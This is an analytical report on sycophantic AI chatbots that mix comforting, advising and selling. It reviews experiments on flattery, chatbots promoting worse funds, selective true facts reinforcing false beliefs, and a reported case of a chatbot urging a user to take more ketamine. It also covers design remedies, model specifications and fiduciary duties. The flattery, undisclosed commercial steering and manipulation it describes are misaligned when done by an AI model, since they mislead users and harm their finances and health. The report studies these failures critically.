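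Even biased advice can contain useful facts and some counterarguments. People may also expect a chatbot to agree with them and so discount its encouragement. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to make people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards, people's choices converged less, though they ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. By this measure, flattery made the advice less valuable, but no worse than having none.

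These results seriously challenge the view that agreeable advice generally makes decisions more extreme. But the stakes were mostly a few dollars or nothing, and people had little personal attachment to the options. Someone who has wanted a café for years may not discount encouragement she badly wants to believe.

Models don't flatter users in every professional task. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) found almost no false reassurance when models reviewed research methods. The models more often recommended changes to passages that were already sound, so someone who accepted every suggestion would waste effort rather than miss a flaw.

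### What users' preferences reward

If people prefer flattering advice, a provider that trains on their ratings or tracks their return visits will tend to reward it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offer some support for this conclusion. They let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

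Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. People rated the researchers' extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was rising over time.

The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with replies that told people they were wrong, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared them with replies from an ordinary chatbot that already flattered people a little. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. If so, providers would have little commercial reason to add more or to remove what is there.

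### Choosing between two funds

A chatbot instructed to promote a particular product can strongly influence financial choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any market gain or loss, someone who invests 50 units at a time keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units with the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second. Someone who invests 100 units at a time keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. Market changes multiply both funds' figures equally, so one fund is better for a given investor whatever the market does.

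Without advice, 64% of people chose whichever of two funds was better for them. Others first talked to either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund, or another participant, who would earn a commission on one of the funds. The table shows how many then chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
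|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |

This is a clear case of over-reliance, or following or depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose well was nearly 30 percentage points lower than with no advice. The same chatbot helped when it promoted the better fund, so a general warning against using AI for financial decisions would also steer people away from useful advice.

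Disclosing a conflict of interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot was presented as the bank's, people knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not know which fund triggered the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for the bias. A disclosure that named the fund might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues did not test one. They cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which persuasive chatbots led more people to pick sponsored products, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce this effect.

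### How many people follow personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested how often people act on a chatbot's advice outside an experiment. They assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

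Of the people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its suggestions. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them, so discussing a personal problem raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. Among those who discussed a personal problem, the rate was 77.7% when the chatbot had their questionnaire answers and other personal details, slightly higher than the 73.6% without them.

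People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. AI graders rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommendation was, and more than 60% of people followed the advice in the highest categories. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow it, but 62% of them said they did.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge where an AI is competent. This is plausible, but following important advice is not over-reliance if the advice is good. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages in the trial contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed them before anyone saw them. The trial also did not assign participants to different levels of stakes, and it relied on their own reports of what they had done.

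People don't seem to accept everything a chatbot suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which few people adopted poorly justified moral advice. This skepticism offers limited protection against flattery, because a sycophantic answer can include plausible reasons.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who did not. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people who act on suggestions may be more likely to improve whatever the advice.

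### How true statements can mislead

A chatbot can reinforce a false belief without saying anything untrue. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

To apply their numbers to the café, suppose it is going to fail. Each day brings two new facts about the local trade, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to failure and a 40% chance of pointing to success. If the café were going to succeed, these chances would be reversed. The woman knows this and starts out 50% sure of success. She assumes that the chatbot picks one of the day's two facts at random and tells her about it. An encouraging fact then multiplies her odds of success by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a discouraging one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard $n$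 more encouraging facts than discouraging ones, her belief $p$ that the café will succeed is:

$$p = \frac{1.5^n}{1 + 1.5^n}$$

Three extra encouraging facts make her 77% sure, and twelve make her 99% sure.

If the chatbot really did choose at random, only 40% of the facts she heard would be encouraging, and she would usually learn the truth. Suppose instead that it always reports a true fact but, when it can, picks one that fits what she has just said. When she sounds hopeful, she hears an encouraging fact unless both facts are discouraging, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so she hears one 64% of the time. When she sounds doubtful, she hears one only if both facts are encouraging, which happens 16% of the time.

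In the model, she voices hope with a probability equal to her belief $p$, so her chance of hearing an encouraging fact is $0.64p + 0.16(1-p)$. At 50% belief this is 40%, the same as with random selection. But once she is more than about 71% sure, the chance exceeds 50%, and the facts then tend to move her belief further from the truth. Three encouraging facts in a row at the start would be enough to push her belief above 71%.

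Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. When the chatbot could invent facts and always flattered, this happened in half of the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common, but the rate still rose with the level of flattery. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem. A flattering chatbot limited to true facts misled the warned user more than one that invented facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

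The simulation shows that careful reasoning and accurate facts are not always enough to protect someone from being misled. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily and gave the simulated user no other source of information. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the work a "formal mathematical proof", which overstates what a simulation can establish about real users.

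Real cases prompted the model. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. They also cite one organisation that has documented almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. This count does not show how common the problem is among a billion users.

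*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a related mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people given this kind of puzzle guess that the numbers rise by two. If an AI then offers 8, 10, 12, the example doesn't test the guess because it fits both the guess and the real rule, whereas 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong.

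Only 5.9% of people who worked with ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen even numbers. Yet people using the ordinary model grew more confident. When the researchers told the AI to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. The puzzle lasted only three rounds, and more people dropped out of the random version, which may have inflated its success rate somewhat.

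### From feeling understood to taking advice

If trust carries over from one role to another, someone who feels understood by an AI companion may also believe what it says about a lease. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this in a three-week experiment. They assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot.

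People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, while people's greater certainty about their own views did not explain it. People also felt more inclined to act on the flattering chatbot's advice. They may therefore have chosen an adviser partly for its qualities as a companion.

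This is evidence that trust transfers, but only within personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The flattering chatbot also agreed with people more, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feeling close to an adviser from the effect of being told one is right. The statistical link through feeling understood is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who felt understood may have differed in other ways.

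Neither this experiment nor the fund experiment tested whether emotional closeness makes people buy more. In the fund experiment, people had never confided in the chatbot and could send it at most ten messages, but it could still lead most of them to choose the worse fund. A chatbot can therefore cost a customer money without an emotional bond, though a bond might make her less likely to ask anyone else for advice.

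## Separating the roles by product, mode or training

If people take a chatbot's advice partly because it makes them feel understood, a provider could separate comforting from advising. It could also separate both from selling, or keep all three together and train the system to meet the same standard of honesty in every role. Each design addresses only some of the conflicts.

| Design | What it can remove | What it leaves |
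|---|---|---|
| Separate products | The effect of comfort ratings and sales targets on the adviser's training | Users who bring everything to one product, and each product's own need for revenue |
| Separate modes in one product | Confusion about the role, and unwanted sharing of memories | Users who don't switch modes, and the provider's interests |
| Routing emotional messages to another model | A poor response to distress | Messages that need both comfort and advice, and all commercial conflicts |
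| A separate system for ads | Sponsors' direct influence on answers | Flattery, and the provider's gain from answers that lead to purchases |
| One character trained to hold across roles | Different standards of honesty in different roles | The provider's need for revenue, and doubt about whether the training holds |

### Separate products

A company could offer the woman with the café a companion, a financial adviser and a shopping agent as three separate products. It could train the companion on how people feel after talking to it and the adviser on grades from accountants, so a soothing tone would never raise the adviser's score for a bad forecast. This is similar to a conclusion drawn from the multitask model, that easily measured and hard-to-measure work should go to different workers.

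Separating the roles works only if people keep to the separation, and Manoli and colleagues found that many don't. The companion needs a rule for what to do when a user asks it about her lease. If it answers, she gets advice from a system trained to comfort, and if it refuses, she may feel rejected when she is already upset. It could send her to the adviser instead, but a company that sells both products earns money from the referral, so it has a commercial reason to make the companion suggest paid advice to people who only want to talk.

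Splitting the products can also make the retention problem worse, because a companion sold on its own offers no other services to keep a user subscribed once she feels better.

### Separate modes in one product

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a health space in ChatGPT that keeps its own memories. OpenAI said at launch that ordinary chats could inform the health space, but that health information would not flow back into ordinary chats. Since 2025, xAI's Grok app has had animated companions that users open separately from the ordinary assistant.

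When the user chooses a mode, the system does not have to guess from a single message which role the user wants. The provider can also set different rules for each mode, for example by having doctors grade the answers in a health mode or by banning ads there. It also helps to share memory between modes in only one direction. If a user tells the companion she has lost her job, the finance mode could use that fact, but the companion would never need her bank balance, and the ad system would need neither.

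However, separate modes help only if she switches between them, and on the evening she lost her job she typed everything into one window. The system could offer to switch when she mentions the lease. Even then, if both modes run on the same model, the adviser keeps whatever tendency to agree the model learned in training. Instructions can reduce that tendency, but in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, even a prompt that put accuracy first did not eliminate it. A label such as "health" or "finance" may also lead people to trust the answers more than their quality warrants.

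### Routing emotional messages to another model

Routing means that software chooses a model for each message, so the user doesn't have to. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was moving them to another model without telling them. OpenAI replied that the switches were temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A user attached to GPT-4o's manner could still be switched to another model just as she confided something painful.

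Some unwanted switches are hard to avoid because emotional messages are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are emotional, which is close to the share in ChatGPT's traffic. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would send 18 emotional messages and about 20 ordinary ones to the other model. More than half of the switches would be mistakes, even though the detector classifies about 98% of all messages correctly. Any detector for something this rare faces the same problem.

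Routing also forces a choice when a message needs two roles. If the woman's frightened message at three in the morning goes to the model chosen to handle distress, that model also has to forecast the café's finances.

In October 2025 OpenAI also improved the default model. This approach relies less on detecting when to switch. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standard by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). These figures cover how the model responds to distress, so they don't show whether its practical advice to distressed people improved.

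### Keeping ads away from the answer

A separate ad system, like the one OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, is meant to keep sponsors from influencing the model's answers, which routing does not do. If the model never sees the ads, a sponsor cannot pay for a sentence in the answer, and an ad's wording cannot sway the model as it did in the Mount Sinai study of drug advertisements.

The provider still gains when answers mention things to buy. A stricter design would also keep ad revenue out of the model's training data and out of the targets of the staff who train it.

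Outsiders could partly test whether a provider keeps advertising separate from its model's answers. If the provider showed ads to a random subset of users, answers to the same questions should be equally likely to name an advertiser in both groups. A difference would mean that the ads were affecting the answers. But equal results would not rule out a bias from training, because both groups would be using the same model. To find that bias, auditors would need to see what the provider rewarded during training.

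Separating ads from answers also suits some business tasks better than others. An ad for a lender can sit below an answer about budgeting. But when the woman asks the system to find her a loan and apply for it, the recommendation is also the sale, so the two cannot be separated, and the conflict remains if the lender pays a commission.

### Honesty as a constraint

The designs above divide the work. Another approach is to keep one system and forbid certain answers in every role. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose making competence the objective and treating accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. By competence they mean understanding the facts well enough to solve the user's actual problem. As a formula, the system picks the answer

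$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in F} K(y)$$

where $K(y)$ is how well answer $y$ solves her problem and $F$ is the set of answers that satisfy all the constraints. If no useful answer satisfies them, the system can decline.

A constraint rules out a misleading answer whatever it scores, whereas giving honesty a weight only lowers the answer's score, so it can still win. In the café example, with the emphasis on comfort, agreement scored 6.4 and the kind but frank assessment 5.6. Suppose the system expects the café to fail, so telling her to go ahead would mislead her. Deducting half a point for misleading answers would still leave agreement ahead, by 5.9 to 5.6.

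Recommending the sponsored loan may be honest if the system names the sponsor and explains the risks. Assuming disclosure left the scores unchanged, the loan would still score higher with the emphasis on revenue, by 6.8 to 3.6. An honesty constraint therefore removes flattery but not the conflict of interest. Kazeev and Phan's proposal addresses that conflict only because its objective excludes revenue, and a provider could adopt the constraints and still add revenue to the objective.

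The proposal also forbids lies told for the user's own good. A system trained only on outcomes might learn that exaggerating a treatment's chances makes patients stick to it, or that leaving out certain facts gets people to abandon a doomed business plan. Kazeev and Phan treat such deception as the mirror image of sycophancy, because it aims to improve people's lives rather than to please them.

The system can still choose the framing, the emphasis and the order in which things come up, roughly as an honest doctor can. At three in the morning it could leave the figures until breakfast and say only that it can't promise the café will work. This freedom needs limits, because Chandra and colleagues' simulation showed that a selection of true facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty excludes answers that are strategically incomplete to win approval, so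 under it the system could postpone the bad news but could not keep leaving it out.

In the business role, the system may write persuasive copy, such as a sales pitch for the café, but it may not fabricate anything, such as a testimonial from a customer who does not exist. Kazeev and Phan admit that this standard is a compromise, because people would stop using an assistant that scolded them for asking for a pitch.

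Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and the constraint is harder to implement than to describe. They suggest checking honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probability estimates. If those estimates had drifted towards what users hope for, the model would pass this check and still mislead the woman. The separate accuracy constraint is meant to catch this by scoring forecasts against what later happens. In training, though, a constraint becomes a very large penalty for answers judged to break the rules, and whoever or whatever judges them will make mistakes.

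### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, none specific to a companion or an adviser. They include honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The Spec's guidance on flattery is that the model should approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. It should not argue for the café just because the woman sounds hopeful, though it can make the best case for it if she asks.

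In a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked, help her reflect, and leave the decision to her. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email that the sender might later regret.

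The value most relevant to reliance is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) also asked models to support people's ties to the wider world, even when a user saw the model as a kind of companion.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers (called operators elsewhere in this account) direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A bank could therefore ask the model to speak from the bank's perspective, so the model's default objectivity protects the woman less in the bank's own help window than in ChatGPT.

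Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A frightened user who wants both comfort and a forecast is one such difficult case. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity along with its detailed guidance on style. The experiments on warmth suggest that users who turn it up or down may sometimes change the advice as well, so warmth may not be only a matter of style.

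Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's rules do, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has widened. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies. It does not include honesty among Claude's absolute prohibitions but wants it to work almost like one. This is the closest either company's document comes to Kazeev and Phan's constraint.

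The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. Claude can give emotional support to a user who relies on it, while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against its users. Whatever an operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. In the bank's window, Claude could be limited to discussing the bank's loans, but it should tell users that it can't compare them with others.

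Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus rarely mentioned that an airline was paying for the recommendation, though the model came out before that version of the constitution.

### Whether good character carries over

A single character is useful only if what a model learns in one role carries over to the others. Two pieces of work from Anthropic suggest different answers on whether it does.

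In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a different task. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved test scores, but separate audits found no such benefit.

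Lindsey leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two sources can both be right, because Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another did not, while Lindsey describes how such efforts have often turned out in practice. The experiment is the better evidence that training on reasons can work. Lindsey's remark comes from a statement of research priorities and does not report a specific test, but it is more recent and covers a wider range of attempts. A provider should therefore expect some training to carry over, without assuming that any particular lesson will.

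The evidence on flattery is more direct. After Anthropic's retraining on relationship advice, sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten common failures, including sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public tests without losing general ability. The strongest methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

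This shows that a fix for sycophancy can still work when the test and the model change, but not that it still works when the role changes. The agents could improve only what a test already measured, and there is still no standard test for a change of role.

### Testing a model by role

Testing a companion that also advises requires deciding which behaviour is acceptable in each role. "I'm always here for you" may be fine from a companion the user asked for but out of place in a tax program. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test that accounts for such differences. They wrote a code of conduct with psychologists and online safety specialists. Under the code, AI products should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and not prolong conversations beyond what users need.

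The messages came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After filtering, 322 real opening messages remained, along with 647 that AI models had rewritten to provoke more failures while keeping the topic and tone. A Claude model then judged each reply using instructions that excuse some behaviour if the user explicitly asked for it.

| Behaviour | Does a user's request excuse it? |
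|---|---|
| Claiming feelings or affection | Yes, for role-play or a companion |
| Encouraging the user to come back | Yes, for a companion or chatty friend |
| Standing in for human relationships | Yes, for a companion or confidant |
| Exaggerated praise | Yes, for a cheerleader |
| Going along with a false or questionable claim | No |
| Not disclosing that it is an AI to someone who treats it as a person | No |

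These rules come close to combining adjustable warmth with fixed honesty. If the woman asks for a companion, the system may say that it missed her, but it must not accept her claim that the café cannot fail, because the judge looks for mistaken beliefs about one's own finances, among other things. The rule on praise is looser than Kazeev and Phan would allow, since a user who asks for a cheerleader can get unfounded praise.

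The exemption for human relationships is the most doubtful. Lonely people are more likely than others to ask for a companion, and under the exemption that request excuses replies that encourage them to withdraw from their friends. Under the code, products should break character when a user shows signs of dependence, but the judge applies this only to the rule about being an AI.

Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. The checks cover situations in which older models had already failed, so these are not rates for everyday use. Across all the models, the most common failures included not disclosing that they were AI and standing in for human relationships, both at 63%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason more before answering made almost no difference. The test does not penalize coldness, which may favor the Grok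 models. An earlier version, Grok 4.6, was the coldest model under the ordinary prompt in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable and a later one had not. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but fourteenth on these conversations, where it failed 64.7% of the checks, partly because it flattered users much more. Failure rates rise automatically in longer conversations because one bad reply fails a check, but that does not explain the fall in rank. The result supports Lindsey's caution, because good behaviour in a first reply did not reliably last even five turns.

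The test provides less evidence about role changes than its exemptions suggest, because the researchers filtered out requests for role-play and personas, so few of the messages would trigger an exemption. They also left out most practical questions. A fuller test would give a model the same message about the lease in an ordinary chat, after a request for companionship, and under a lender's system prompt. The model should judge the café the same way in all three, though its warmth could vary.

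### The case for one system

There is a strong argument for keeping comfort and advice together. The chat histories that Karnam and colleagues studied show that people mix the two anyway. A design that depends on people choosing the right window for each problem will fail for many of them, probably most often when they are least able to think about the choice.

An adviser may also give better advice if it has been told of a user's distress. The question about the lease looks routine by itself, but a system that has been told the woman lost her job that day can suggest that she sign nothing for two weeks, check what her employer owes her, and speak to her husband before committing the household's savings. A question about the largest safe dose of a sleeping pill may signal a risk of suicide if the user wrote an hour earlier that she could not go on, and a separate health tool would receive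 only the question.

Many people who ask a chatbot about debt or grief cannot afford an accountant or a therapist, so the realistic alternative is often no advice at all. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that even somewhat sycophantic advice can be better than none. A provider that stopped its companion from advising could deprive the people with the fewest other options of useful advice.

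Separate roles can still share context. With the user's permission, a companion could tell an adviser that she lost her job and is frightened, but leave out her belief that the café cannot fail. The adviser would have this context without having been trained on comfort ratings. Such selective sharing would need care, since Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems tend to keep a user's mistaken claims and drop the corrections. It would also be less reliable in an emergency, when the companion might leave out a detail that mattered. Every part of a product should probably share any signs of danger it detects.

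People's habit of mixing roles is weaker support for adding sales. It shows that they find a single chat window convenient. The argument from context doesn't depend on the adviser earning a commission, because a system can know that the woman is frightened and short of money without having a stake in which loan she takes.

The argument from cost is hardest to reconcile with advertising. It is strongest for people who can't afford to pay, and ChatGPT shows ads only in its cheapest plans. The people who most need the chatbot because they have no accountant are therefore also the most likely to see a lender's ad below its advice.

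## What providers owe users in ethics and law

An accountant who steered a client towards a loan in return for a secret payment from the lender would break a duty to the client. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the provider of an AI assistant can owe its users a similar duty. Current law mostly does not impose one. American states have instead written rules for particular kinds of chatbot, which are hard to apply to a system that serves as companion, adviser and business agent at once.

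### How a provider could become a fiduciary

Trustees and lawyers owe fiduciary duties to the people who depend on their judgment. Lange extends such duties to AI, starting from three features of the relationship between a provider and a regular user. The provider has discretion over how the system behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The user is vulnerable because she cannot inspect the training or tests, and changing her settings or leaving does not protect her from decisions made for reasons unrelated to her welfare. She also comes to rely on the provider as she shares more about herself and gets used to the system.

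These features are not enough by themselves, since an employer has discretion over things that matter greatly to an employee without being her fiduciary. Lange also requires an undertaking, which is an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. A provider makes this commitment through design, because a system built to advise or console people appears attentive and concerned for them, and so invites them to rely on it. According to Lange, fiduciary doctrine typically treats such undertakings as binding even when a contract disclaims them, so a clause in the terms of service would not settle the matter.

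The undertaking is stronger when the system has a purpose such as companionship or sensitive advice, when its design invites personal disclosure, and when it is used over a long period. Lange thinks a general assistant meets all three conditions once someone has used it for months and given it personal context. On this account, a provider would probably owe fiduciary duties to the woman with the café, but not to a stranger who asked one question about leases. If a bank deploys the model, each company has duties for the part it controls, so the provider answers for the training and the bank for what it puts in the system prompt.

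The undertaking is the most disputable step. A hotel receptionist can be attentive and ask how a guest is feeling without becoming the guest's trustee. Lange can reply that the guest doesn't confide in the receptionist every evening for months. That is a fair answer for a companion, but it is less convincing for an assistant bought to fix spreadsheets, where most of the intimacy may have come from the user.

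### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

Loyalty, one of four duties Lange derives, forbids the provider to put its own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's, though the provider may still make a profit. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally gains from breaks this duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict has already made her judgment unreliable. By the same reasoning, a provider could be disloyal without harming anyone, so it could not rebut a complaint about loyalty by citing the month-long trials that found little lasting effect on people's mental health.

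Care requires competent and informed judgment, which includes trying to find out what is going wrong. A user sees one conversation at a time, while the provider can detect gradually increasing dependence across thousands of users. Lange holds that a provider that could look for such patterns and doesn't is at fault, regardless of what it would have found. Lange admits that this monitoring is a form of power over users. A provider may limit it to protect their privacy, but not to avoid learning about problems.

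Candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. A companion should not promise permanence that its provider won't guarantee, and the provider should notify users before a significant change. The replies themselves also have to be candid, because people forget a sign-up warning about flattery or assume that the reply in front of them is an exception.

Good faith limits the reasons for which a provider may use its power to revise a relationship. Lange imagines a provider that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects to lose some engagement. The provider announces the change and explains why. Lange argues that this still breaches good faith, because users signed up for an assistant and did not authorise the provider to impose its own idea of what is good for them.

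That example is hard to reconcile with the duty of candour, because a provider would stop its assistant from flattering people by making it push back more often. Anthropic did roughly this when it retrained Claude on relationship advice. Lange allows changes required by law or safety. When a change rests mainly on the provider's view of users' welfare, Lange asks for stronger justification and, where possible, a user setting. One workable reading is that a provider must remove unfounded agreement but should let the user choose the tone. The provider would still have to decide which replies were unfounded, and Lange wants independent reviewers to check such decisions.

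### Applying the rule on conflicts to the café

Lange describes an order of remedies for conflicts of interest in fiduciary practice. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgment. If she can do neither, she must stop the conflicted activity.

Suppose a lender pays the provider for each loan the woman signs. The provider can eliminate this conflict by refusing the payment and charging her a subscription. If it insists that it needs lenders' money, it would have to stop the payment from influencing recommendations, for example by hiding from the model which lenders pay and letting outsiders test whether those lenders are still recommended more often. If the tests show a bias that the provider can't remove, it must stop recommending lenders, though it could still explain how interest works.

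The income from her subscription is harder to deal with. A company that sells subscriptions cannot stop gaining from renewals, so it can only neutralise this interest. Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behaviour, having outsiders review the training, recording why the company made each decision, and naming who is accountable. If none of this works, the company must presumably stop training on retention. Lange does not say whether a provider that failed at this would have to withdraw the whole product.

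No such remedy applies when the woman's wish for comfort conflicts with her need for an accurate forecast, because both interests are hers. But Lange distinguishes three kinds of training signal that help to sort the mixed cases. Signals that track real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings track benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the provider knows that the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or income create a conflict of interest from the start. By this test, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in April 2025 looks like a failure of care but not of loyalty, since the company soon withdrew the update.

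### Whether engagement is harder to separate than commission

Lange claims that neutralising a conflict is harder for an AI provider than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is distinct from the advice she gives, whereas engagement with a commercial assistant is closely tied to the training objective, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

Once training has rewarded a model for replies that bring people back, the effect is spread through the model's parameters, and the provider can't remove it the way it could cancel a commission. Leaving retention out of the training target may not fully prevent this, because people tend to return to an assistant they rate highly, so training on ratings would bring back some of the same pressure.

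A human adviser is harder to separate from her incentives than Lange suggests. Years of working on commission shape which products feel suitable to her, and a firm that promotes its most successful salespeople will fill its senior posts with people who recommend readily. Nobody can rerun her career on a salary to see what she would have said. A provider can approximate this with a model by training one version with a signal and one without it, then asking both about the café. The conflict may therefore be harder to remove from a finished model than from an adviser's contract, but it is easier to test for and easier to avoid before training starts.

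The claim also depends on what providers optimise for. Lange writes that providers optimise commercial assistants for engagement, but there is little public evidence of this for general assistants. This lack of evidence is a reason for the independent review Lange proposes.

### Divided loyalties and the contract view

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies that collect sensitive data should owe users duties resembling those of doctors and lawyers. The best-known objection to this kind of duty is Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which points out that company directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. A company that depends on targeted advertising cannot be loyal to its users without giving up much of its income, whereas a doctor's income doesn't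 normally depend on holding patients' attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would be hard to enforce across millions of users, and that it would make dominant companies look trustworthy and so weaken the case for stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

Balkin answered that duties to shareholders never permit a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That resolves the formal conflict, but directors would still have an incentive to find the least costly way to comply. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects. This weakens the objection a little, although under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

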